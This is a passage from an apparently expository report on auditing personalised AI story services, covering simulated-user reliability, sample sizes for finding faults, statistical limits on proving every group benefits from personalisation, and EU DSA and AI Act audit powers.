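A simulated user can also change during a conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, had five models play students with different levels of ADHD-related behaviour in 3,952 conversations of nine turns each. The simulated students described themselves consistently on a questionnaire. But in free conversation, those with moderate or high levels showed less and less of the behaviour, according to ratings by other models. Regular scripted questions about school situations reduced this decline by up to 97%.

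If a simulated reader who is supposed to be in distress drifts out of that role and becomes calmer, the service will look safer than it is. Asking whether the reader is still distressed may not reveal this, because it can still describe itself as distressed after it has stopped behaving that way. The tester should check what the reader writes and script some of the difficult moments.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a check for personas built from short chats, where nobody knows the person's real character. The simulated person fills in a personality questionnaire, chooses what to do in 30 situations and answers 18 open questions. The average correlation between the questionnaire and the behaviour ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, depending on the model and the type of persona. The researchers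 say that this measures internal consistency, not fidelity to a human. The check can therefore expose an incoherent simulated user, but it can't detect when a coherent one has the wrong tastes.

### How closely the messages and verdicts match

SimulatorArena contains 909 real conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants, half about maths problems and half about writing documents. After each conversation, the person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Dou and colleagues then had a language model play each user and another model rate the resulting conversations.

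The basic simulators were polite and wordy. In the maths conversations, people wrote an average of 15.5 words per message, while a simulator told to think before replying wrote 89.5. Adding a detailed user profile reduced this to 23.5. The simulators still struggled to leave out formal mathematical notation or to make grammatical mistakes. They also followed traits about how the user interacts less well as the profile specified more traits.

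Profiles also raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

These correlations provide little evidence about whether the simulator can predict an individual's judgment, because each compares 27 group averages, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or with each type of document. This matters because when two people had worked with the same assistant on the same document topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases.

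For documents, people also rated seven of the nine assistants similarly, and only the two Phi-3 models differed. If the six Phi-3 groups ranked last, a simulator that put them last and ordered the other 21 at random would have an average correlation of about 0.52 with people's ranking. Recognising a bad assistant is much easier than comparing two good versions of a story service.

The profiles also held more information than a tester would usually have, because Dou and colleagues extracted them from the same conversations that the simulators then tried to reproduce. A tester who wants to predict how Ruth will react next month has only her past behaviour, so the simulators would probably do worse on new sessions.

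### Too much difference between groups

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones. They used 10 questions from a survey of American attitudes and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries. Four models received a real respondent's demographic details and predicted that person's answers.

In tests on two surveys, one American and one international, models simulating individuals from their demographics predicted answers no better than a lookup table that gives the most common answer among other respondents with similar demographics. For the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. For the international survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while models asked for a single answer were right only 17.0% to 24.9% of the time.

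The models did much better on the overall spread of answers. When asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, they came very close to the real American distribution. But they exaggerated how much people's answers depended on their group. The researchers measured this with

η² = variation between groups / total variation

which is 0 if knowing someone's group reveals nothing about their answer and 1 if it determines the answer. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Larger models were no better.

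This is compatible with Zollo and colleagues' finding that persona prompts produce preferences that are too uniform, because simulated people in the same group can be too alike while the groups look too different. Suppose the variation among real people is 0.10 between groups and 0.90 within them, so η² is 10%. If a simulation keeps the differences between groups but reduces the variation within them to 0.07, η² rises to 59%. Chen and colleagues also found that the gaps between groups were themselves two to four times too large.

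Simulated users can misrepresent the groups they stand for. If the story service used them to find out which age group most dislikes unresolved endings, its simulated 70-year-olds might all dislike them, although many real ones would not. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models picked the wrong group as most extreme in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. Zhu and colleagues found a nearly perfect association, 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, between simulated clinicians' professions and their priorities when reviewing a patient record. That looks more like a stereotype of each profession than the variety found among real colleagues.

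These results come from demographic prompts and questions about social attitudes, so they don't show that simulated users built from long reading histories would do as badly. It is still useful to compare those simulated users with the lookup table. If the service can predict readers' choices just as well from other subscribers' ratings, the simulation adds nothing to its estimate.

### Evidence that averages can be right

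Benomar and colleagues obtained better results with a simpler question. They collected past A/B tests from a shopping site and kept the 40 with clear results. They asked 935 simulated shoppers to rate both designs in each test and predicted that the design with the higher average rating would win. The prediction was right in 15 of 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of 20 that measured subscriptions. An earlier system, SimAB, matched the results of 67% of 47 real tests, according to the same paper.

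The simulated users were more accurate when their profiles included detailed behaviour. When the researchers reduced the profiles to demographics, accuracy fell from 75% to 65% for clicks and from 80% to 30% for subscriptions. Profiles built from public shopping data did about as well as those built from the site's own data, with 70% accuracy for clicks and 90% for subscriptions.

Such averages can be right even if individual predictions are poor. If each simulated shopper had only a 52% chance of preferring the winning design, and their errors were independent, the majority vote of 935 shoppers would be right about 89% of the time, and that of 100 shoppers about 66%. Yet accuracy hardly changed when the researchers used only 100 shoppers, so the remaining errors were probably shared by nearly all of them, and adding more shoppers wouldn't correct such errors.

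The format of the question also mattered. Accuracy was only 40% to 45% when each shopper saw one design at a time. The researchers think the shoppers had trouble scoring consistently without a comparison. Drift may also have contributed, since a shopper's persona could change between designs when it saw them separately. The story service could show a simulated reader two stories together, but not two versions of a year's use.

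The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers excluded tests with ambiguous results and compared several question formats on the same 40 tests that provided the final figures. Using the same question format, accuracy over the 40 tests was 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% with Haiku and 60% with Opus. The researchers propose using simulation to discard weak designs before a real test, not to replace the test.

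Even a ranking of two designs can depend on how the user is described in the prompt. In another study by Zhu and colleagues, simulated clients with personas preferred one revision of a contract to another by 17 percentage points, while those without personas preferred the other revision by nearly 16 points. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal.

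### Correcting the average with real verdicts

A tester who has some real verdicts can use them to correct the simulation's average. The method is

corrected average = average simulated verdict + average of (human verdict − simulated verdict)

where the last term comes from a small random sample of real users, each paired with a simulated version who judges the same outputs.

Suppose simulated readers choose the personalised story over the generic one in 72% of a very large number of pairs. The service then asks 400 real readers to judge one pair each. They choose the personalised story in 55% of these pairs, while their simulated versions choose it in 70%. The simulation is too favourable by 15 points, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 15 = 57%.

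This correction removes the simulation's average error, but it can add noise. If simulated and real verdicts are only weakly related, subtracting one from the other gives a less precise estimate than using the real verdicts alone. The solution is to multiply every simulated verdict by a weight λ:

corrected average = λ × average simulated verdict + average of (human verdict − λ × simulated verdict)

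With a weight of zero, the tester ignores the simulation. Suppose simulation is unlimited, so that only the n human verdicts add uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ_H² + λ²σ_S² − 2λrσ_Hσ_S) / n

where σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human and simulated verdicts and r is the correlation between them. The best weight is λ = rσ_H/σ_S, which reduces the variance to σ_H²(1 − r²)/n. The n human verdicts are then worth n/(1 − r²) verdicts without the simulation.

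| Correlation between single verdicts | Worth of 400 human verdicts, best weight | Worth with λ = 1 and equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 409 | 235 |
| 0.3 | 440 | 286 |
| 0.5 | 533 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 784 | 667 |

When simulated and human verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, unlimited simulation saves the service only 40 human verdicts. At a correlation of 0.7, it nearly doubles the effective size of the human sample.

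The formula needs the correlation between single verdicts, so it can't use SimulatorArena's 0.77, which is a correlation between group averages. The maths conversations fall into 27 groups of about 17 each. If the human and simulated ratings share only a common effect of the group and otherwise vary independently, a correlation of 0.15 between single conversations becomes about 0.75 between group averages. A simulator with a high published correlation could therefore add the equivalent of only nine verdicts to a sample of 400.

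The correction also applies only to the version and readers used to measure it. A simulator that overrates the slow version by 15 points may overrate the brisk one by 5, so the service needs verdicts from real readers on both. An average correction can hide opposite errors in different groups, so a claim about the group that gains least needs verdicts from real readers in that group.

The 400 readers may not be a random sample either, since keen readers are more likely to volunteer. Statisticians often correct for this kind of bias with a doubly robust estimator, which here would combine two models. One would predict a reader's real verdict from the simulated verdict and facts about the reader, and the other would estimate how likely each kind of reader was to volunteer. The service would average the predictions over all subscribers, then add the volunteers' average prediction error, giving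 more weight to the kinds of reader who rarely volunteer. If at least one of the models is right, the estimate is right on average in a large sample.

Guerdan and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply this approach to imperfect personas. Lin and colleagues suggest it for simulated populations that stop resembling the original population as testers add details to control drift. But the estimate can be wrong if both models are wrong. The approach also can't help with a kind of reader who never volunteers, because there is no human verdict from such readers to correct the prediction.

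Testers may have no real verdicts for a dangerous profile, because they can't ethically send harmful stories to people in crisis to see how they react. The correction is therefore least available for the profiles that testers have the strongest reason to simulate.

### When a simulated result counts as evidence

A tester should count a simulated result as evidence of a failure if it meets three conditions:

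- A person can confirm the fault from the transcript without relying on the simulated user's opinion.
- A real user could plausibly have produced the same history and requests.
- The fault appears again when the tester repeats the run.

Suppose that, after 40 sessions with a simulated reader who is angry with his neighbour, the service writes a story containing workable instructions for poisoning the neighbour. The instructions are real even though the reader is simulated, so a reviewer can check them against the universal requirements, regardless of whether the reader would have enjoyed the story. If this happens in three of 20 runs, the developer has a fault to fix, but the 15% rate doesn't show how often it happens to real subscribers. Repeating the final request with no profile would show whether the history caused the problem.

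A complaint from a simulated reader is much weaker evidence. If simulated readers over 70 say they prefer the generic stories, the cause could be the service or the model's stereotype of older people. The result is a good reason to ask real readers over 70, but it doesn't show that the service is failing them.

Finding no fault is weaker evidence still, because it depends on the simulated users covering everything that real ones might do. One believable failure shows that failure is possible, but no number of clean runs can test behaviour that the simulator never produces. Suppose 0.5% of the service's 5 million subscribers write in short, misspelt bursts that lead it to estimate their age wrongly. A simulator that always writes neat sentences could complete 10,000 runs without a fault while those 25,000 people were at risk. Such gaps are likely because simulated users tend to write too politely,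 resemble others in their group too closely and lose difficult traits as a conversation continues.

The tester can make a clean result more informative by planting faults. For example, the tester could attach the wrong profiles to some accounts, or weaken the age rules in a test copy of the service, and count how many of these faults the simulated sessions expose. If the sessions expose only 12 of 20, a clean result on the real service deserves little confidence. Exposing all 20 would be more reassuring, but only about faults similar to those planted.

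## Choosing how many users and outputs to sample

Simulated readers can show that a fault is possible, but not how many real subscribers it affects. Estimating that takes a sampled audit, in which an auditor inspects some of the users and outputs and generalises to the rest. The sample size needed depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A few thousand users may be enough to find a rare fault, but showing that personalisation helps every group can take more verdicts than a service has subscribers.

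### Finding a rare fault

Suppose the invented story service has a fault that gives some children an adult's age rules, and that it reaches one subscriber in 2,000, or 2,500 people. If an auditor checks n subscribers at random, the chance of missing every affected account is

(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

With 1,000 subscribers, this is 0.61, so the audit will probably miss the fault. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the auditor needs

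n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 5,990

The size of the service hardly affects how many subscribers the auditor needs to sample. If the same fault reached one subscriber in 2,000 at a service with only 50,000 subscribers, the auditor would still need to sample about 5,600 of them.

By the same calculation, if an auditor finds no case among n randomly chosen users, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean accounts, the fault could still affect about 0.3% of subscribers, or 15,000 people.

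These figures assume that one story from an affected account always reveals the fault. If only one in five of its stories does, an auditor who reads one story per account needs about 30,000 accounts. Reading ten stories per account reduces this to about 6,700 accounts, because an affected account then has an 89% chance of showing the fault at least once, but it increases the number of stories to read from 30,000 to 67,000. If every story from an affected account shows the fault but reviewers notice it only 80% of the time, the auditor needs about 7,500 accounts instead of 5,990.

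### Why to count users and not outputs

An auditor can collect many stories from few people. For example, an auditor might read ten stories from each of 600 subscribers. If the service has recorded a child's age wrongly, all ten of that child's stories may break the age rule, so the auditor learns little from the other nine after reading the first.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between results for the same user, ρ. It is 0 if one story's result gives no clue to the next, and 1 if all of a user's stories pass or fail together. With u users and s stories from each, the sample is worth

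u × s / (1 + (s − 1)ρ)

independent stories. If ρ is 0.5, the 6,000 stories are worth 6,000/5.5, or about 1,091. If 90% of them pass, the margin of error is therefore about 1.8 percentage points, not the 0.8 points that 6,000 independent stories would give.

Reading more stories from the same users adds little information. A hundred stories from each of the 600 users would be as informative as 1,188 independent stories, and no number of stories per user could raise this above 1,200. The number of users matters even more for a rare fault that depends on the user's profile. A sample of 600 users has a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects one user in 2,000, however many stories the auditor reads from each.

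One story per user is therefore the most informative way to spend a fixed amount of reading. But adding a user also costs something, since the auditor may have to get permission and set up access to the account. The number of stories per user that gives the most precise average for the money is about

√((cost of adding a user / cost of reading a story) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If adding a user takes as much work as reading four stories, the best number of stories to read per user is two when ρ, the correlation between errors in the same user's stories, is 0.5, and six when it is 0.1. The auditor can estimate ρ from a small pilot. It will probably be high for errors such as a wrong age, which affects every story for that user, and lower for occasional factual slips.

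### Sampling more where faults are likely

A random sample consists mostly of typical adults with ordinary requests, whose stories are probably the safest. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides subscribers into groups (strata) and decides how many to draw from each.

Suppose 100,000 subscribers show some sign of risk, such as having a child's account or a history of violent requests, and 2,000 of the 2,500 affected people are among them. The rate in this group is 2%, so a random sample of 149 of its accounts has a 95% chance of including at least one affected person. A random sample from the whole service would need 5,990 accounts to have the same chance.

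To estimate how common a fault is across the service, the auditor then has to undo the uneven sampling by weighting each account by the number of subscribers it represents. The table shows invented results for a more common fault:

| Stratum | Subscribers | Accounts checked | Subscribers each account represents | Accounts with the fault | Estimated subscribers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
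| Signs of risk | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Everyone else | 4,900,000 | 500 | 9,800 | 5 | 49,000 |

The weighted estimate is 57,000 people, or 1.14% of subscribers. Without the weights, 45 faults in 1,000 accounts would suggest 4.5%, or 225,000 people.

This sample is better for finding faults among high-risk subscribers but worse for estimating the overall rate. Its standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for a simple random sample of 1,000, because most of the estimate depends on the five faults in the larger stratum. The auditor also can't leave that stratum out, since the signs of risk may be wrong and some faults will be unexpected.

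Users with unusual tastes should have their own stratum, since a simple random sample will probably miss a small group. If the auditor could put all 1,000 subscribers who share an unusual taste into a stratum of the 50,000 least typical profiles, they would make up 2% of it, and a random sample of 149 accounts from that stratum would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Distance from the average profile is a poor way to find subscribers with unusual tastes. Two subscribers may both be far from the average while sharing their tastes with a million others, and someone whose profile is halfway between theirs may be very unusual. A better measure is the distance from each subscriber to, say, the 10,000th most similar subscriber, which is short for anyone with a common taste. This measure still relies on the service's own profiles. Someone whose profile is wrong or nearly empty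 may look typical, so the auditor should also sample extra accounts with short histories.

### A gain on average

Sampling for faults shows what goes wrong, but not whether personalisation benefits readers. The easiest version of that question is whether it benefits the average reader. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) compares matching options to people with giving everyone the single option that works best overall. For the story service, this might mean comparing stories matched to each reader with brisk stories for everyone.

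People can respond differently to an option even when matching options to each person would bring no benefit. If Ruth slightly preferred brisk stories and Owen strongly preferred them, brisk stories would still be best for both.

Li and Brunskill's test divides past data into six parts. It uses three to learn a rule for matching people to options and to find the best single option, and others to learn how outcomes depend on the person and the option. It then measures the benefit on a part it has not yet used. The test rotates the parts and repeats the process with many random divisions of the data, because the result of a single division can be misleading. On data about treatments for depression, a simpler method that divided the data once found a significant benefit in 8% of random divisions, while their test found no significant benefit.

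The test was also tried on 10,214 participants in a job training trial, with the wages of the 18- and 19-year-olds altered so that matching would help. It estimated an average benefit of about $10 a week, 3.6 standard errors above zero. So a sample of about 10,000 was enough to detect this average benefit, but the test doesn't check each group separately.

### The group that gains least

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, introduced the benefit of personalisation and gave it a formal definition. If R₀(g) is the generic system's error rate for group g and Rₚ(g) is the personalised system's, then

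benefit of personalisation = the smallest value of R₀(g) − Rₚ(g) over all groups g

They studied classifiers, whose yes-or-no predictions are either right or wrong. For stories, an "error" could be a story that dissatisfies its reader.

In one example, Monteiro Paes and colleagues added sex, race and immigration status to a classifier trained on a public dataset of US census records. This lowered its overall error on separate test data from 19.5% to 19.3% but raised it for six of the eight groups. Among non-white resident men, the error rose from 21.6% to 24.4%, so the benefit of personalisation was −2.8 points. Some of the other losses could easily be due to chance. For instance, a loss of 1.2 points in a group of 248 people is about three more errors.

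This happens in other datasets too. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023) found that personalising clinical predictions often fails to improve them for some of the groups that supply personal data. They also describe how a developer can check for this by training one additional model. The story service wouldn't need another model, since it can check by switching the profile off.

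Monteiro Paes and colleagues add that no group should get better results when the system treats it as another group. An auditor could check this by swapping profiles between groups. The paper's main theorem, however, covers only the comparison with the generic system.

### A limit on what any test can show

The theorem applies to an auditor who has to decide between two possibilities: personalisation makes at least one group worse off, or every group gains at least ε. The auditor can make two mistakes, approving a system that harms a group or rejecting one that helps everybody. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define the error of a test as the average of the rates of these two mistakes. For d groups of equal size, with m samples from each, they give

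worst-case error ≥ 1 − (1/√d)(1 + 4ε²)^(m/2)

No test can have a lower worst-case error than this. The minimum error rises with the number of groups and falls with the number of samples.

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so k attributes produce 2ᵏ groups. To show how quickly testing becomes impossible, Monteiro Paes and colleagues imagine a sample of 8 billion, one for each person in the world, and a gain of one percentage point:

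| Attributes | Groups | Samples per group | Minimum error as published | Half of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 262,144 | 30,517 | 13% | 6% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 15,258 | 97% | 49% |

Adding one attribute halves the number of samples per group. Since m is in the exponent, the term that the formula subtracts from 1 falls from 0.87 to 0.03.

The published 97% can't be right for an average of two error rates. An auditor who approved every system without looking at any data would always be wrong about the harmful ones and never about the helpful ones, an average error of 50%. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar bound that includes the factor of ½ missing from the published formula and can't exceed 50%. The published formula is correct for the sum of the two error rates, so the averages are half as large. The jump is then from 6%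 to 49%, and with 19 attributes a test is still hardly better than tossing a coin.

### Applying the limit to the story service

Suppose the story service describes its subscribers by ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they are over 60. It wants to show that each of the 1,024 groups gains at least five points, for example because readers in the group are content with 65% of personalised stories and 60% of generic ones. To bring the published bound down to 50%, the service needs

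(1 + 4 × 0.05²)^(m/2) = √1,024 / 2 = 16

m = 2 × ln(16) / ln(1.01) ≈ 558

With 558 from each group, this comes to about 571,000 judged outputs, and the same reader also judges a generic version of each one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare an error of 50% to a coin toss. Halving that error still leaves one decision in four wrong.

The figure of 571,000 judged outputs is a minimum. A service with fewer can't have a reliable test in the worst case, and even that many may not be enough. The outputs must also be independent. If the service took ten from each reader and the correlation between them was 0.5, it would need 5.5 times as many, or about 3.1 million. Using a model to predict readers' verdicts would raise the number again, because the model makes errors.

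Monteiro Paes and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that the number of samples per group should exceed the number of groups, though one passage of the paper reverses it. The formula is better because the rule doesn't account for the size of the gain. For 1,024 groups, the rule requires more than 1,024 samples from each group whatever the gain, while the formula gives 558 for a gain of five points and about 13,900 for a gain of one point.

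Estimating the benefit is no easier than testing for it. Another theorem in the paper shows that the worst-case mean squared error of any estimate is at least ln(d/4)/(16m), where d is the number of groups and m is the number of samples from each. With 1,024 groups and 558 samples from each, the typical error in the worst case is therefore at least 2.5 points, half the gain the service is looking for.

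The lowest estimate among the groups also tends to be too low. Suppose every group gains five points, and in half of the pairs readers are content with both stories or with neither. Each group's estimate then has a standard error of about three points. The lowest of 1,024 such estimates will usually be more than three standard errors below the truth, at about −5 points, so the service would seem to harm a group even though it helps all of them. An auditor should retest the lowest-scoring groups with new readers before concluding that the service harms them.

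### When fewer samples are enough

The bound describes the worst case, and auditing may be easier on real data. The worst case is hard because the auditor has to find one small loss without knowing which group suffered it. In their proof, Cornelis and colleagues compare a system under which no group gains or loses with one under which a single group, equally likely to be any of them, loses ε.

An auditor who already suspects which group is affected doesn't have this problem. If readers are again satisfied with both stories or with neither in half of the pairs, about 1,570 pairs from that group give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain or loss at the 5% significance level. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that knowing more about the data can relax their limits. In an experiment based on the census records, their estimates of the benefit were more accurate than the worst-case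 minimum.

The number of samples needed also falls if similar groups behave alike. If the 1,024 groups fall into 32 types of reader, and everyone of the same type gains equally, the minimum drops from 571,000 judged outputs to about 6,700. As with partial pooling, this assumption can hide a group that does worse than others like it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also assume that all groups are the same size and that every outcome is either right or wrong. They consider equal sizes an optimistic assumption, so testing is generally harder when group sizes differ.

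### Unequal groups and marks out of ten

Cornelis and colleagues extend the theorem to unequal groups and to outcomes that can take any value. For yes-or-no outcomes and equal groups, their bound is

worst-case error ≥ ½ × (1 − (1/(2√d)) × √((1 + ε²)ᵐ − 1))

(One statement of the formula in their appendix has 4ε² in place of ε², but the derivation below it and their sample sizes use ε².)

It is stricter than the earlier bound because it is based on a harder case, in which exactly one of the two systems is right every time. In that case the results vary as much as they can, so a small average gain is harder to see. With a sample of 8 billion, the minimum error now reaches 25% at 17 attributes. For the story service and a gain of five points, the smallest samples that bring the minimum error down to 25% are:

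| Attributes | Groups | Judged outputs, 2022 bound after halving | Judged outputs, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 560 | 7,040 |
| 5 | 32 | 6,700 | 44,800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 571,000 | 2.8 million |
| 15 | 32,768 | 29.7 million | 136 million |

With 15 attributes, even the lower figure is about six judged outputs for every subscriber.

Marks can carry more information than yes-or-no answers. Suppose readers mark both versions of a story out of ten. If the differences between the two marks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the minimum for each group is

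m = (σ²/ε²) × ln(1 + d)

for an error of 25%. With a standard deviation of two marks and a gain of half a mark, this is 111 pairs per group, or about 114,000 for all 1,024 groups. The figure isn't directly comparable with 2.8 million, because a gain of half a mark is not the same as a five-point rise in the share of contented readers. But it suggests that the service should record how much readers like each story as well as whether they were content with it.

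The general formula averages over groups, so when they differ in size, a few very large groups can lower the error bound even though the small ones remain impossible to test. The auditor should therefore also apply the formula to the smallest group alone. If that group has supplied 100 judged outputs, any test for a five-point gain within it has a worst-case error of at least 37%.

### What happened with hospital data

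Cornelis and colleagues applied their bound to records of patients in intensive care. They trained one model to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days, and another that also used the patient's age group and whether the patient was white. On 13,337 test patients, the extra information reduced the overall error rate by 0.26 percentage points. But for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45, it raised the error rate by 2.16 points, which is about 15 more wrong predictions.

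They wanted to know whether every group gained at least 0.2 points. The minimum error was above 40%, so they concluded that no test could answer this and that a hospital would probably keep the generic model. By their formula, reducing the minimum error to 25% would take about 402,000 patients per group, even with only four equal groups. In a much smaller dataset on heart disease, the minimum error would fall to 25% only if the auditor tested for a gain of at least 11.6 points.

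The bound is less useful when it is low. When the model predicted length of stay in days, the minimum error was below 5%. The smallest gain was 0.0021 on the paper's scale, just above the threshold of 0.002, and Cornelis and colleagues counted this as evidence that every group gained. But a low minimum error only means that the theorem doesn't rule out a reliable test. It doesn't show that comparing the estimate with the threshold is reliable. An auditor would also need a confidence interval for each group, and with a margin of 0.0001 it might well include zero.

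### Testing fewer groups

A service that wants to claim a gain for every group can make the task manageable by choosing a few groups in advance. Suppose the story service chooses eight. The system has to pass in all eight, so the auditor can test each group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. This works because a system that gives some group no gain will pass that group's test at most 5% of the time.

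A good system has to pass all eight tests. If each group really gains five points and half of the pairs are again ties, a 90% chance of passing them all requires about 3,020 pairs per group, or 24,000 in total. Each pair takes about 20 minutes to read, so the service could ask 24,000 subscribers to judge one pair each. The same procedure with 1,024 groups would need about 5.9 million pairs, more than one for every subscriber.

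The service should sample these readers separately from each group, not at random from all subscribers. A random sample of 24,000 pairs would include only about 240 from a group with 1% of subscribers, but that group needs 3,020.

Age bands are easy to define, but at least one of the eight groups should consist of readers with unusual tastes or short histories, because they may have more to lose from a bad profile. If the auditor chose the groups after seeing the results, the service could leave out the ones that lost. If the eight groups were equal in size, each would contain 625,000 people, and a group's average could look good even if thousands of its readers were disappointed.

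## What auditors and regulators can see and what they can certify

To draw 3,000 readers from each of eight groups, an auditor needs a list of subscribers that shows each subscriber's group. At the invented story service, only the developer has such a list. An overseer's choice of checks therefore depends on what the developer is willing to share or can be legally required to share.

### Who can run which check

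The developer holds every profile, request, story and rating, and can switch profiles off. An outside auditor may be limited to test accounts that it opens and fills with invented histories. Some auditors recruit real users, who run tests through their own accounts, as Wang and colleagues' 800 participants did. Others ask users to export and donate their past requests and outputs. A regulator may be able to demand the developer's records.

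| Access | Checks it permits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with logs, profiles and the generic model | Profile swaps, comparisons with generic output, random samples of all subscribers, variety across the whole service | Readers' own verdicts, unless it asks for them |
| Auditor with test accounts | Changed names, long simulated histories, universal requirements | How often a fault reaches real subscribers |
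| Auditor with recruited users | Blind tests of fit, later verdicts, universal requirements with real profiles | Subscribers who don't volunteer |
| Auditor with donated data | Faults in past stories, changes in one reader's stories over time | Repeats of the same request, with and without the profile |
| Regulator who can demand records | Random samples from the full list, re-marking of the developer's own tests | Anything the developer didn't record or the law doesn't cover |

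A developer could recognise test accounts and treat them more carefully than real ones. An auditor can check for this by asking recruited users to make the same requests as the test accounts and seeing whether the users get faulty stories more often.

The gap in donated data is easier to close. If Ruth donates a story from last March, nobody can repeat the request fairly, because her profile has since changed. The service could save a copy of the profile and the version number with each story. If a profile takes two kilobytes and every subscriber gets a story a day, this adds only about 10 gigabytes a day.

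Even full records are weak evidence if the developer chooses which ones to hand over. A simple procedure makes this harder:

1. The developer fixes the list of accounts and gives the auditor a hash of each account's records. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from the data, and it changes if the data change.
2. The auditor then picks accounts at random.
3. The developer hands over the records for those accounts, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.

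The developer could still leave embarrassing accounts off the list. But if it left out 1% of all accounts at random, an auditor who had separately recruited 300 subscribers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them missing from the list.

### What European law opens up

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules by naming it a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million such users for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

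Article 37 of the DSA requires an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing. These duties concern the service as people use it, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether the company tested it with profiles switched on. But Article 37 doesn't require a specific test such as a profile swap.

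It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the auditor may examine. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the new duties apply to the search function, and that many questions will remain open until the Commission begins supervision. A parent who asks ChatGPT for a bedtime story may not be using search. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so no audit of ChatGPT under Article 37 is due yet.

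Article 40 covers access to data. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, distinguishes authorities' own requests from access for researchers they have vetted. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) state that these researchers must be studying systemic risks in the EU. According to a Weizenbaum Institute policy paper, they can request clearly non-public data, such as personalised recommendation histories. By the same reasoning, they could request records of personalised answers.

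In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator that also supervises ChatGPT under the DSA, tells researchers to consider first whether publicly accessible data would be enough. It rarely will be for personalised generation, because a story that only one user receives is not public.

National authorities began assessing the first applications from researchers in October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research. Even access to public data went poorly in its first year. The Weizenbaum Institute describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and low-quality data.

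Another DSA rule could help auditors more than either article. Search Engine Journal reports that designated services with recommender systems must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. If this applied to generated answers, anyone with an account could get generic output to compare with personalised output. But a company could argue that a system that writes new text isn't recommending anything.

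The Commission has already applied the DSA to generated content by investigating a platform that distributes it. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The case concerns a requirement that applies whatever individual users prefer.

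### Powers over models and over systems

The EU's AI Act treats a model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, separately from the systems that companies build on it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of the most advanced models, request access to a model for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of global turnover and have a model withdrawn. The Commission still says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers.

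An evaluation of the model alone would be offline, so Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it could poorly reflect what users receive.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to put more systems under the Commission's supervision. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and any system that is part of a very large platform or search engine. Google's illustrated storybooks, for example, would come under the AI Office because Google also makes Gemini. If the invented story service licensed its model from an unrelated firm, a national authority would supervise the service instead.

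The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep any data needed to check compliance. It can also inspect premises in the EU, copy records and appoint independent auditors. It can use many of these powers before it opens a formal investigation. These powers would let an official run profile swaps on the real product and draw a random sample of accounts, much as the developer could.

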